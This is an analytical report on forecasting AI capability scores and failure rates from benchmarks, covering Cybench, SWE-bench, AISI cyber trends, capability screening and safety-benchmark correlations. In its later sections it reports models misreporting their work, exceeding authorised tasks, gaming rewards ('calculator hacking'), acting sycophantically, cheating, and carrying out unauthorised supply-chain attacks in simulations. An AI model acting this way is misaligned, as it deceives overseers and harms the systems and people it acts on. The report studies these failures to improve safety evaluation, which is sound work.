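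A more likely cause is that few people had yet tried hard to get good Cybench scores. Pimpale and colleagues gave this explanation for why their two Cybench forecasts were only 11 points apart, compared with 33 for SWE-bench Verified. A high-elicitation forecast fitted to results obtained with little elicitation will be too low once developers try harder. Pimpale and colleagues also warned that models trained to reason at length might progress faster than the forecasts implied, since almost all the models in their data predated that approach.

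For RE-Bench, the only forecast assumed low elicitation, and the 1.13 came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. The two missing tasks can't account for the gap, because Gemini's average would still have been 0.81 if it had made no progress on them. Test conditions might account for more of it. METR's data gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.51, whereas Epoch AI gives the same model 0.61 at the end of 2024. Time limits also matter. A May 2025 update in AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* reports that o4-mini beat the median human expert when it had a total budget of 32 hours. The forecast was too low for the best attainable score, but its accuracy under the low elicitation it assumed is unclear.

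A proper test of the low-elicitation forecasts would run the newer models with the same simple scaffold. The closest published figures come from unknown set-ups. *AI in 2025*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, puts coding agents at 74% on SWE-bench in November 2025, which is 20 points above the forecast. TakeoverBench, a website that tracks dangerous capabilities, lists 55% on Cybench for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and 38% for Claude Opus 4.1, released in August. The 55% matches the forecast, but this is weak evidence that the forecast was accurate because the scaffold is unknown.

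Pimpale and colleagues also gave 95% intervals for the dates when models would reach certain scores. For 90% on Cybench with high elicitation, the interval ran from April 2026 to April 2029. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 100% on the 35 of 40 tasks that Anthropic used. It probably reached 90% before the interval began, but this is uncertain because it would score 87.5% on the full test if it failed the other five tasks. For a RE-Bench score of 1, the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. The actual date fell within this interval, which is unsurprising because it spans nearly eight years.

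The test was small, with three targets on one date. The same change in training methods affected all three, and the forecasts erred in different directions, so adding a fixed correction to future forecasts would not clearly help.

### Flawed items in SWE-bench Verified

The overestimate on SWE-bench Verified may reflect flaws in the benchmark as much as flaws in the forecast. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create the benchmark, recommended that developers stop using it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) bases this recommendation on an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed, which found that at least 59.4% of those problems had tests that reject correct solutions.

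That is about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. Models must sometimes pass the flawed tests, because Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models it ran. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the forecast of 87% could not have come true. Epoch AI also cites estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems are faulty, and doubts that faulty problems held scores down to 80%.

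The audit also found a flaw that raises scores. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce original bug fixes written by humans, presumably because the code was in their training data. A memorised fix can pass even a test that rejects other correct solutions, because the test was designed around that fix. Nobody knows whether this outweighs the effect of the flawed tests, which lower scores. The 80.9% is therefore a poor measure of how well models can program, although it reliably records how they did on the benchmark.

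The ceiling also affects the forecast, because Pimpale and colleagues assumed that models could eventually reach 100%. Their forecast of 87% is 1.4 units further along their curve than the best public score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 62.2%. With a ceiling of 90%, moving the same distance would give about 81%. This calculation is rough, since refitting the curve would also change its slope, and the close match with the actual score of 80.9% is partly luck. Still, the assumed ceiling alone could account for an error of 6 points.

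Other forecasters also overestimated scores on this benchmark. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. OpenAI suggested SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but leading models' scores on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro for flaws.

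### Cyber capability by date alone

A simpler way to forecast is to extend a trend over time, without using a measure of general capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has tracked such a trend for cyber-attack skills. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. This "time horizon" was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

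AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each date. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months. In February 2026, after new results and analysis, it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Starting from a horizon of 16 minutes, the revision roughly doubles the forecast for a year later, from about 45 minutes to 94.

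Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were isolated jumps or the start of a faster trend.

Before those models arrived, the trend had looked stable. When AISI removed each model in turn and refitted the curve, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This leave-one-out check shows only that no single old model determined the result.

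AISI says explicitly that the curve is not a prediction, so it would be unfair to treat this as a failed forecast. The suite can show that both models were far above the old trend, but it has too few long tasks to measure how far. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time within AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens, and the sixth when AISI removed the limit. Without that limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon.

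A trend based on dates gives every leading model released in the same month the same forecast. AISI's own results show why that is a problem. A later version of Mythos Preview completed both of its simulated network attacks, including one that no model had completed before, while GPT-5.5 completed one of the two. A regression that used each model's benchmark scores could in principle distinguish between them, though only after someone had run the benchmarks, and nobody has published such a forecast for these models. (Estimates from solutions to easy cybersecurity tasks did well over a short recent period, as an earlier section described.)

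General capability trends have the same weakness. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale and estimates that the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. It notes that every model to advance the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, so the trend may already have changed in a way the interval doesn't cover.

### Using benchmark scores to skip dangerous-capability tests

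Developers also use benchmark scores to decide which models need expensive tests. They compare a new model's scores with fixed limits or an older model's scores, and rarely fit a regression. If the new model scores low enough, they conclude that it lacks the dangerous capability.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy for developers whose models are well behind the best. It proposes a General Capability Threshold, a list of maximum scores on benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Each developer sets these scores conservatively, below the best scores of early 2024. A second list, the Pre-Hazard Thresholds, covers benchmarks that are cheap to run and more directly related to each danger, such as questions about laboratory protocols for biological weapons and tests of finding software vulnerabilities for cyber-attacks.

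A model must stay below every limit on both lists, and the developer must not have trained it specially on chemical or biological data. If any condition is not met, the developer must start more intensive testing, then repeat the tests at least every six months and whenever it trains a model with four times the effective compute of the last one tested.

Unlike a regression, this rule has no coefficients to estimate, so it can't overfit a small sample. Low scores on other benchmarks also can't offset a high score on one, so a model with one unusual strength can still trigger further tests if a benchmark covers that strength. However, the rule gives no error estimate, so a developer that sets the limit at 60% can't calculate how often a model scoring 59% would turn out to be dangerous.

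The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes a related practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. A "relative capability assessment" compares a new model with one that has already been tested. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than an older model that the developer judged safe to release, the developer can treat the new one as safe too. If the older model was safe because of its safeguards, the developer can also clear a new model that performs about as well, provided it will have the same safeguards.

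Such a comparison takes days, because most of the benchmarks are automated. Testing whether a model has a specific skill needed for an attack can take up to a couple of weeks, or longer if the results are worrying. Simulating whole attacks with human participants takes so many resources that it may not be feasible for every model.

Developers use similar comparisons for their leading models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 begins its risk assessment by stating that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. Anthropic also ran evaluations on Opus 5, so the comparison supplemented the testing.

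### The case for skipping tests and the untested link

Screening models by benchmark score is easiest to justify when they are far below the limit. Most models are small or specialised, and putting all of them through a human study would take experts away from the few that might be dangerous. If a model scores 30% on a benchmark where the older, safe model scored 70%, even a large error in the link between benchmark and danger probably wouldn't change the conclusion. A low limit also leads to the less harmful kind of error, in which the developer runs an unnecessary test.

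"Low" has to be judged by the dangerous capability, but the limits are set on a different measure. METR acknowledges that simple benchmarks are only an approximate proxy. The Frontier Model Forum says that extrapolating from benchmarks becomes less reliable as models approach a threshold of concern. It also says that developers often do too little to check whether a benchmark measures what it should. It advises assessing a model separately when it gains a new kind of ability, even if its benchmark scores are below the frontier.

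*Declare and Justify* raises a more basic objection. Screening works only if a model must acquire the cheaply measured skill before the dangerous one, with enough of a gap between them for evaluators to notice. Researchers have no good methods for establishing either. The two abilities might appear together, or a model might find a route to the dangerous task that doesn't need the measured skill at all. (An able model might also decline to use the ability, but how often models behave unsafely is a separate target, which the next section covers.)

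The same work noted in 2024 that capability forecasts had no track record, and that there might be few model generations in which to build one. Outcomes are now known for the forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues, but the record contains only one relevant cyber result, in which the forecast was too low, and no comparable result for help with biological weapons.

Screening can also prevent the record from growing, because developers who never run the expensive test on models below the limit never learn whether any of those models would have passed it. If a developer did test 20 such models and found none dangerous, the true rate of missed dangers could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence, treating the models as independent). Twenty models from one generation would provide even weaker evidence about the next. Testing a random few of the cleared models from each generation would be a fairly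 cheap way to check whether the limit still works.

*Declare and Justify* proposes that regulators require developers to list and justify such assumptions, and halt development if the justification is inadequate. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) is more flexible. It would limit reliance on a measurement to uses supported by evidence, and require more evidence when an error would be more severe or harder to reverse. Under that standard, a developer could, for example, use benchmark scores to postpone a test for a model with limited release, but would need much stronger evidence to publish a model's weights, which it could not recall.

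### A decision near the danger line

A regression at least lets a developer calculate how much a generation shift would matter. Suppose a developer must add safeguards to any model that scores above 60 on an expensive test. The developer fits a regression to the results of 20 older models, using one benchmark as the predictor. For a new model, the regression forecasts a score of 40, with a standard error of 10 points.

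With 20 models and two coefficients, counting the constant, there are 18 degrees of freedom. The multiplier for a one-sided 95% bound is then 1.734, from the t distribution. The bound is

$$40 + 1.734 \times 10 = 57.3$$

This is below 60, so a developer that follows the 95% rule skips the test.

Now add a generation shift that is equally likely to be up or down and has a standard deviation of 8 points. If it is independent of the other errors, the variances add up:

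$$\sqrt{10^2 + 8^2} = 12.8 \qquad\qquad 40 + 1.734 \times 12.8 = 62.2$$

The bound is now above the danger line, and the same rule tells the developer to run the test.

| | No shift | Shift with standard deviation 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 10 | 12.8 |
| One-sided 95% bound | 57.3 | 62.2 |
| Chance of a score above 60 | About 3% | About 7% |
| Highest forecast at which the rule allows skipping | 42.7 | 37.8 |

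(Using 18 degrees of freedom for the combined error is an approximation. With the smaller multiplier from the normal distribution, 1.645, the bound would be 61.1 and the decision would be the same.)

The decision changes once the standard deviation of the shift exceeds about 5.7 points. Developers have little data for estimating that number, because each past change of generation supplies only one observation, however many models were in it. If three past shifts gave an estimate of 8, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation would run from about 4.5 to 30. At the lower end the developer could skip the test, and at the upper end the forecast would be nearly useless. The 16-point miss on Cybench suggests that 8 isn't an extreme assumption, although that forecast also had to predict general capability from the date.

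The calculation also assumes that shifts average zero. If new training methods raised the target by an average of 5 points more than the benchmark implied, the bound would be 67.

The 95% rule is arbitrary. If running the test would prevent the harm caused by releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, skipping it is worthwhile only when the chance of a score above 60, multiplied by the cost of that harm, is less than the cost of the test. At a 3% chance, the harm would have to cost less than about 33 times as much as the test, and at 7%, less than about 15 times as much. The harm from a model that helps with biological weapons would surely cost far more than that, so the developer should run the test even if it is confident that no shift has occurred.

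## Forecasts of failure rates

A failure rate measures how often a model does something its developer or user does not want, such as misreporting its work or attacking a computer it was told to leave alone. A forecaster could use regression to predict either this rate or a capability score, which measures how often a model succeeds at a task, but the failure rate is usually much harder to predict.

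Many failures require both an ability and a tendency to use it. If the two are independent, the failure rate is the chance that the model can do the harmful thing multiplied by the chance that it tries. Suppose an older model could complete an attack in 10% of trials and attempts it in 20%, which gives a failure rate of 2%. The developer halves the tendency to 10% in the new model, but this model could complete the attack in 80% of trials, so its failure rate rises to 8%. Ordinary benchmarks help to estimate the ability but provide little information about the tendency. Other failures, such as refunding a customer the wrong amount, come from a lack of ability and should become rarer as models improve.

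Developers also deliberately change the relation between capability and failure by training models to fail less often. When they find too many failures in testing, they usually adjust the training and test again.

### Rates close to zero

If evaluators run 300 trials and see no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, because a 1% rate would produce this result about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). At that rate, a service that handles a million conversations a day would have 10,000 failures a day. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so lowering the bound to 0.01% takes 30,000 trials without a failure.

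Small counts also make it hard to rank models. If two models have true failure rates of 0.5% and 1% and evaluators test each 300 times, the safer model will show at least as many failures as the other about a third of the time.

Logistic regression works on the log-odds scale, the same logit scale that BenchPress uses, where a rate of 1% is −4.6. If that forecast is one unit too low, the actual rate is −3.6, or 2.7%. The same error on a forecast of 50% means an actual rate of 73%. The error is only 1.7 percentage points in the first case, compared with 23 in the second, but the 1% forecast missed nearly two-thirds of the failures. For rare failures, it is therefore better to report the ratio of the actual rate to the forecast than the typical error in percentage points.

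Errors of this size are common. Pimpale and colleagues forecast a Cybench score of 66%, but the actual score was 82%, an error of about 0.85 log-odds units. With the same error, a failure rate forecast at 1% would actually be 2.3%.

A measured rate of zero has no finite log-odds, so analysts often add half a failure and one trial. A model with no failures in 300 trials is then assigned a failure rate of 0.17%, and a model with none in 3,000 trials is assigned 0.017%. The regression would use a failure rate ten times lower for the second model, although the data differ only in the number of trials.

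### How safety scores follow capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow general capability across 26 chat models. The title term means presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, which is easy to do if a safety benchmark mostly measures capability. If the two are closely linked, forecasters could use capability scores to help predict the safety score.

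They standardised scores on 12 capability benchmarks and, much as Ruan and colleagues did, used the first principal component as a capability score. This component accounted for 71% of the variance. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, which compares the models' ranks on the two measures and is 1 if the ranks are identical. They reversed scales where necessary so that a higher safety score was always better.

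| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat refusals | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
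| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability. ETHICS tests what a model knows about morality, and more capable models know more. WMDP is also a knowledge test, but it is scored in reverse, so its correlation with capability was negative. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that a more capable model will know more about dangerous biology. Sycophancy is a tendency rather than a kind of knowledge, and the more capable models were more sycophantic.

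The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of property. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy was only 0.20 on a measure that isolates this match, but 0.96 on the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes. This is because the Brier score also improves when the model is right more often.

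In the conference version of the study, Ren and colleagues used 24 base models and 22 chat models, and their results show how training can change the relation. Chat models are trained further to follow instructions and, usually, to refuse harmful requests.

| Safety test | Correlation, base models | Correlation, chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing chemical and biological requests (HarmBench) | −0.54 | −0.04 |
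| Refusing cybercrime requests (HarmBench) | −0.50 | −0.07 |
| Refusing to help with cyberattacks (CyberSecEval 2, MITRE task) | −0.25 | 0.55 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.91 | −0.87 |

A regression fitted to the base models would have predicted that more capable models comply with more harmful requests. Among the chat models, this relationship almost disappeared on two of the tests and reversed on the third, though the knowledge itself still rose with capability.

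MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that measures power-seeking and ethical violations in text adventure games, has correlations of −0.46 to −0.53 in the preprint but 0.46 to 0.55 in the conference version. The sizes are so similar that one version probably has the scale reversed. The two versions would lead to opposite forecasts.

### From a correlation to a forecast

A correlation of −0.67 means capability accounts for about 45% of the variance in the models' sycophancy ranks. If the 26 models are treated as independent, the true correlation could be from about −0.4 to −0.8. For Discrim-Eval the range is about −0.1 to 0.6, so capability may still be related to discrimination.

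Ranks also don't give a rate, because the ranking would be the same whether sycophancy rose from 1% to 2% or from 10% to 60%. To forecast a rate, a forecaster has to fit a curve to the scores themselves. Ren and colleagues did not do this or predict scores for any withheld models, since their aim was to find out what the benchmarks measure.

The models tested ranged from half a billion parameters to the large Mixtral 8x22B, and a correlation, like R², looks stronger over a wide range. If the relation is linear with constant scatter, the correlation of −0.67 would shrink to about −0.29 among models with a third of that spread in capability.

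Ren and colleagues warn that the correlations depend on which models and capability benchmarks they chose. The models they chose, such as Llama 3, also predate reasoning models, so a forecaster should recalculate the correlations on current models before relying on them. Two studies from 2026 examine the behaviour of newer models, but neither repeats this analysis.

### Accuracy and reliability in agents

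Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, compared accuracy with reliability in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing and files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. They ran every task five times, then repeated the tests after rewording instructions, injecting tool faults and changing data formats.

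The reliability score averages how consistently a model behaves on repeated runs, how well it handles changed conditions, and how well its confidence predicts its success. Over two years of releases, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy improved much more.

Calibration improved noticeably, but on GAIA the models' confidence did not become better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

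The definition of consistency may also contribute. For a task with success rate p, the consistency of outcomes is

$$(2p-1)^2$$

A model that fails all five runs of a task has a consistency score of 1 on that task, the same as a model that succeeds in all five. If a better model succeeds in three of the five, the score falls to 0.04. A small model can therefore be very consistent because it reliably fails, and improving capability can lower the score before raising it.

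Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the overall score because an average could hide rare but severe failures. On τ-bench, they checked whether models broke rules such as verifying a customer's identity. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The most capable recent models had the lowest violation rates, so the study doesn't support a general claim that safety lags behind capability. However, another language model judged the violations, and the sample was small. A model that broke no rules in 130 runs (26 tasks, five times each) could still have a true violation rate above 2%, and repeats of the same task provide less evidence than new tasks would.

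### Predicting which situations cause failures

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether language models can predict their own behaviour. They used nine evaluations of behaviours such as sycophancy, cheating on tasks and lying under pressure, and divided each evaluation into conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each condition was a school or professional subject, and the measured rate was how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected.

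The 12 model versions did barely better than chance at predicting their own behavior from a description of the situation, with an average correlation of 0.04 between predicted and actual rates across conditions. Using the average of the other models' measured rates as the forecast gave a correlation of 0.53. That forecast worked very well for cheating (0.89) and fairly well for sycophancy (0.67), but poorly on two tests of whether agents follow a company's policy (−0.09 and 0.38).

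Older models may help show where a new model is likely to cheat, but agents' policy violations seem to depend more on the particular model. The correlations would be just as high if the new model failed ten times as often everywhere. The averages also included models of all ages, so this was not a backtest.

These tests are also less informative when failure rates are near zero. Suppose a model's true failure rates average 2% across conditions, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and evaluators run 100 trials per condition. Sampling error then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and even a perfect forecast would have a correlation of only about 0.58 with the measured rates. Blandfort and Pawar calculated a similar upper limit for each model and evaluation, and dropped cases where the rates were too noisy or nearly constant. Dropping those cases is fair to the methods they compared,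 but it means the results provide little evidence about models that almost never fail.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. OpenAI's head of safety systems described a balance between keeping an agent within its limits and letting it push through obstacles.

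These reports give no failure rates, and nobody seems to have published a forecast that they could contradict. They do show that a model can get better at complex tasks while getting worse at staying within its limits.

Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports figures for earlier OpenAI models on a related test, which measured how often models in AISI's simulations carried out an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain.

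| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (smaller set of tests) | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

The rate of completed attacks rose by 1.8 units on the log-odds scale from Sol to Astra. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because an attack counts only if the model completes it. The figures therefore don't show how much the tendency to attack changed. AISI ran the tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the models may have suspected that they were in a simulation.

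The rate of supply-chain attacks rose with capability, while rule-breaking on τ-bench fell in the most capable models. Many of the τ-bench violations were mistakes, such as wrong amounts, which better models make less often, whereas a supply-chain attack takes skill. A single regression for "unsafe behaviour" would mix failures that become more common as capability rises with failures that become less common, so a forecaster needs a separate target for each kind.

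Decisions like OpenAI's also affect the data. If developers hold back the models that fail most, a table of released models will contain too few high failure rates. A regression fitted to that table will tend to underestimate the failure rate of a model that developers have not yet decided whether to release.

### A regression tested on the next release

None of these studies fits a regression from ordinary benchmark scores to failure rates and tests it on a later model generation. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It compared three ways to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT.

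One forecasting method was a regression that fitted a straight line for each category of disallowed content. Each line related the logarithm of earlier GPT-5 models' failure rates in use to the logarithm of their results on a safety test, which consisted of real prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. Only three earlier models were available, so each line's two coefficients were estimated from at most three points.

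The second method was to assume that each failure rate would stay the same as in the previous model.

The third method simulated deployment. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the reply for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies was the forecast, so this method needed no regression.

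The researchers froze the forecasts before looking at GPT-5.4's actual failure rates, although they had updated the method once after the model's release. The simulation beat the regression in six of nine categories, and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). When a failure rate had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions based on the change in safety-test results.

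The assumption that failure rates would not change was harder to beat. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average. It did better in eight of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Repeating the last known rate is therefore a sensible baseline for any forecast of failures, though it cannot predict a change.

Across GPT-5.4 and two earlier releases, the correlation between simulated and actual rates of misbehaviour was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is limited evidence of forecasting skill, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, and the last known rates would probably correlate strongly too. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

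Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as tools that behaved differently. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Better engineering might improve the simulation considerably, but the regression would need data from more models to improve. Successive releases in the GPT-5 series are also an easier test than a change of generation.

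### Rare failures of one model

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of comparing models by forecasting each model from its own behaviour, without benchmark scores. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, they asked whether tests on a few hundred prompts could predict the worst result among tens of thousands.

A prompt that gets a refusal almost every time may still get a harmful answer once in a million attempts. Jones and colleagues estimated the probability of a harmful answer, p, for every prompt in a small sample. They converted each p to a score, −log(−log p), and fitted a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that scored at least as high. Extending the line forecasts p for the worst prompt in a larger sample.

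Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of one in a million (1 in 10⁶), and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000 (1 in 10⁴). The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the line implies that it falls by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

| Number of prompts | Probability of a harmful answer from the worst prompt |
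|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |

Most of the tests used Claude 3 and 3.5 models and prompts asking how to make dangerous chemical or biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, Jones and colleagues predicted the probability of failure on the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72% of the time. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of 50, so some misses must have been far larger. In percentage points, the average error was under 2, but that figure makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the highest scores.

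These tests mostly measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which is quick to compute. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key word. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

The method assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same source. Real attackers change their prompts when they see what works, and Jones and colleagues did not test this. The method also needs access to the finished model, because the line has to be fitted again for each model. It could help a developer decide whether a clean test of 1,000 prompts is reassuring, but it can't forecast the failure rate of a model that doesn't exist yet.

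### Forecasts from training data

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to predict whether fine-tuning will cause a failure before the model is trained. Fine-tuning a model on data with a narrow flaw, such as bad advice in one field, can make it misbehave much more widely. Their benchmark has over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would significantly increase a particular kind of failure. It covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure.

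The researchers fine-tuned the models and then gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind of failure. Each question had one misaligned option. They counted a failure as emerging if the model chose that option significantly more often than before fine-tuning, and if the increase was larger than harmless training would explain.

Their best forecaster is a logistic regression with four predictors:

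- how often this kind of failure emerged in earlier training runs
- how consistently the dataset pushes towards it, as judged by a language model that reads the data
- the strongest push in the dataset towards any kind of failure
- how often the model chose the misaligned option before training

None of these is an ordinary capability benchmark. Chen and colleagues kept the equation linear because more flexible ones fitted the training cases better but generalised worse.

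The regression was fitted to the 12 weaker models and tested on the five strongest, using datasets not used in the fitting. In 80% of pairs made up of one case where the failure emerged and one where it didn't, the regression gave the higher probability to the case where it emerged. Leading language models given only the question did so in 48% to 65% of pairs.

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.134. About 22% of the test cases were failures, so always forecasting 22% would score 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.172. The out-of-sample R² relative to the test cases' mean is therefore 1 − 0.134/0.172, or about 0.22. The forecasts improve on that baseline for new models and new data, but they leave most of the variation unexplained.

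The strength split is also a less demanding test than it sounds. The strongest models included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which were well behind the leading models of 2026, and random splits gave almost the same accuracy. The method forecasts whether a failure rate will rise, but not how high it will be.

Multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does in open conversation. When Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove suspect training examples, the models usually gave fewer misaligned answers, but there was no clear benefit in simulated conversations. Each training run used only 1,000 examples and no reinforcement learning. The problems reported in GPT-6.1 Astra involved an agent using tools on complex tasks, a setting in which the method has not yet been tested.
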